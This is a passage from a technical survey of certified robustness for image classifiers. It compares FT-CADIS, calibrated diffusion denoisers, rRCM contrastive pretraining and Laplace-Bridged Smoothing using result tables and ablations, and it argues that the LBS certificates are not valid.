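|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all copies | 0.633 | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| The same plus L_adv | 0.726 | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Full FT-CADIS | 0.784 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| Full, L_adv on every image | 0.374 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The penalty adds 0.093 to the ACR, and dropping the spoiled copies adds 0.058. Certified accuracy falls by 6 points at radius 0 and rises by 6 points at radius 1.5, a pattern that matches networks trained from scratch. Without the condition that every copy be correct, training collapses to chance accuracy.

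The noise-averaged target hardly matters. At σ = 0.5, replacing it with the plain label changed the ACR from 0.806 to 0.802, well within sampling error. Averaging over the shifted copies instead of taking the worst one gave 0.792, also too small a difference to resolve with 1,000 images.

### Calibrating the denoiser

In 2023, Jeong and Shin instead fine-tuned the diffusion model and kept the classifier frozen. On ImageNet this updates 552 million parameters, compared with 0.9 million for FT-CADIS. They aim for a denoiser that gives consistent outputs when the original image is recoverable and varied ones when it is not, so that an unrecoverable image does not produce a confident wrong vote. They combine this with Multiscale, their scheme for choosing among several noise levels.

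The benefit appears in accuracy at radius 0. Jang and colleagues list a version that certifies 32.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 and labels 85.1% correctly at radius 0. The unmodified ViT pipeline of Carlini and colleagues certifies a similar 32.1% but labels only 77.0% correctly. The method is weak at large radii. On ImageNet it certifies 14.6% at radius 2.0, against 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues, whose classifier is more than three times as large. These figures reflect both the calibrated denoiser and the choice of noise level, so we can't tell from them how much calibration contributes.

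### Pretraining representations to agree across noise

A diffusion model in front of the classifier is expensive. Carlini and colleagues' pipeline takes almost four minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies, according to Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. Their model, rRCM, folds the denoising into the classifier and needs six seconds. (*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) goes the other way and uses the diffusion model itself to classify noisy images.)

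Pretraining uses no labels. Lei and colleagues take an image xᵢ, draw one noise vector and add it at two neighbouring strengths, which gives a noisier version aᵢ and a slightly cleaner version bᵢ. The network g turns each into a vector, and the loss for image i in a batch is

−log [exp(cos(g(aᵢ), g(bᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(g(aᵢ), g(bⱼ))/τ)],

where cos is the cosine similarity and τ = 0.2. The loss is small when the two versions of an image have similar vectors and versions of different images do not. Repeated over all strengths, it links very noisy images step by step to clean ones. A second loss of the same form compares two augmented views of the clean image, such as different crops. Without it the network tends to settle on trivial representations.

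Fine-tuning then brings back consistency regularisation. For two noisy copies with predictions p and p′ the loss is

−log p_y − η₁ · Σ_c p_c log p′_c − η₂ · Σ_c p_c log p_c,

with η₁ = 10 at σ = 0.25 and 20 at higher noise, and η₂ = 0.5 throughout. Lei and colleagues had trouble training a ViT from scratch with this loss, but after pretraining it converged smoothly. The entropy may be part of the trouble. The middle term already contains the entropy of p, so the formula as printed gives entropy a weight of more than 10, where Jeong and Shin used 0.5.

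On 500 ImageNet images, Lei and colleagues compared rRCM with their own run of Carlini and colleagues' pipeline, using a classifier of the same size and 10,000 copies for both:

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, then ViT | 76.2 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 76.6 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 | 22.0 |

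The gain is within sampling error up to radius 0.5 and about 4 to 6 points at larger radii. Lei and colleagues report no run without the consistency term, so none of the gain can be attributed to that term. They do isolate the effect of the pretraining. They pretrained a network of the same size on CIFAR-10 with MoCo-v3, a standard contrastive method, added Gaussian noise to its augmentations, and fine-tuned it with the same settings. This network did clearly worse at every radius.

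The headline CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at radius 1.0, 39.2%, is partly due to fine-tuning the network at σ = 1.0 but certifying it at σ = 0.5. The network fine-tuned and certified at σ = 0.5 reaches 36.4%, which is the fairer comparison because most earlier papers searched only over matched noise levels.

### Certified accuracy by radius, and where it comes from

The two tables compare the methods, using the best noise level at each radius. CAT-RS and SmoothAdv use no denoiser. FT-CADIS's figure at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 comes from a subset of 1,000 images.

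| CIFAR-10 | Test images | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-RS | 10,000 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 |
| Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned ViT | 10,000 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| FT-CADIS | 10,000 | 80.3 | 68.0 | 54.5 | 39.9 |
| rRCM | 500 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Worst-case noise | 500 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

| ImageNet | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
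|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 500 | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 26 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | – |
| rRCM, 177 million parameters | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| FT-CADIS | 1,000 | 71.9 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 30.7 |
| Random-noise fine-tuning | 100 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 |
| Worst-case noise | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 |

FT-CADIS beats Carlini and colleagues by 10 points at radius 2.0 on ImageNet, but it also uses a different pretrained classifier and fine-tunes it, while Carlini and colleagues did not fine-tune theirs. A baseline fine-tuned with random noise suggests that these differences account for most of the gap. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained this baseline without a penalty, on a classifier as large as the one in FT-CADIS, and it scored within about 4 points of FT-CADIS at every radius. This is weak evidence because it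 comes from only 100 images, but no ImageNet ablation of FT-CADIS's loss contradicts it.

Lei and colleagues tested the effect of network size more cleanly. They doubled the depth of rRCM and raised its parameter count from 90 to 177 million, with the same pretraining data. Certified accuracy rose by 1 point at radius 0.5 and by about 5 points at radii from 1.0 to 2.0, roughly as much as rRCM's whole advantage over the diffusion pipeline. The best comparison for extra data comes from SmoothAdv, whose certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the added data from 67.4% to 74.9% at radius 0.25, but only from 38.3% to 39.6% at radius 1.0.

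In ablations that change only the loss, the penalty or worst-case search adds about 4 to 6 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at large radii. Ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images usually adds more.

Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within them. At σ = 1.0 and radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues' 110-layer network certifies 37.6% of images after plain fine-tuning, while the much larger ViT of Jang and colleagues certifies 28.1% with the same loss. The smaller network's advantage is unexpected and exceeds three standard errors. Some difference in set-up probably explains it, so the 46.6% in the CIFAR-10 table should not be read as an improvement over FT-CADIS.

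### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, aim to do without both noise in training and a denoiser. Their procedure, LBS, never runs the network on a noisy image:

1. Run the network once on the clean image to get its logits, and compute how the last hidden layer changes with small changes in the input.
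2. Assume that the network is linear around the image. Gaussian noise then produces Gaussian logits, centred on the clean ones, with a covariance that follows from step 1 and from an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of softmax scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from it, count how often the top class has the largest share, and put the Clopper–Pearson bound on that frequency into σΦ⁻¹.

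Step 4 bounds the votes of the Dirichlet distribution. The theorem needs the votes of the network under noise, and the two can be very far apart. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with a network trained on clean images, Lin and colleagues report these certified accuracies:

| Procedure | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the network under noise | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LBS | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

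A valid certificate at radius 1.0 requires a correct answer on the unperturbed image. The smoothed classifier answers correctly on 8.4% of images, so it can't have a certified radius of 1.0 on 75.2% of them. There is also no proof that LBS's own prediction stays constant within the stated radius. That prediction starts from the clean logits of an undefended network, and Carlini and colleagues note that attacks at radius 0.5 often reduce the accuracy of such networks to almost zero.

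Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of step 3, but only when the covariance of the logits is small, and they do not subtract the error from the radius. The bound does not cover step 2, which is the larger problem. The linear approximation in that step holds for small perturbations, but a noise vector at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10.

LBS takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 1.4 seconds instead of 691 for a small network on a Raspberry Pi. It is faster because it skips the measurement that the guarantee depends on. Lin and colleagues also tried LBS on networks trained with noise, whose real votes are far more decisive, and its certified accuracy fell.
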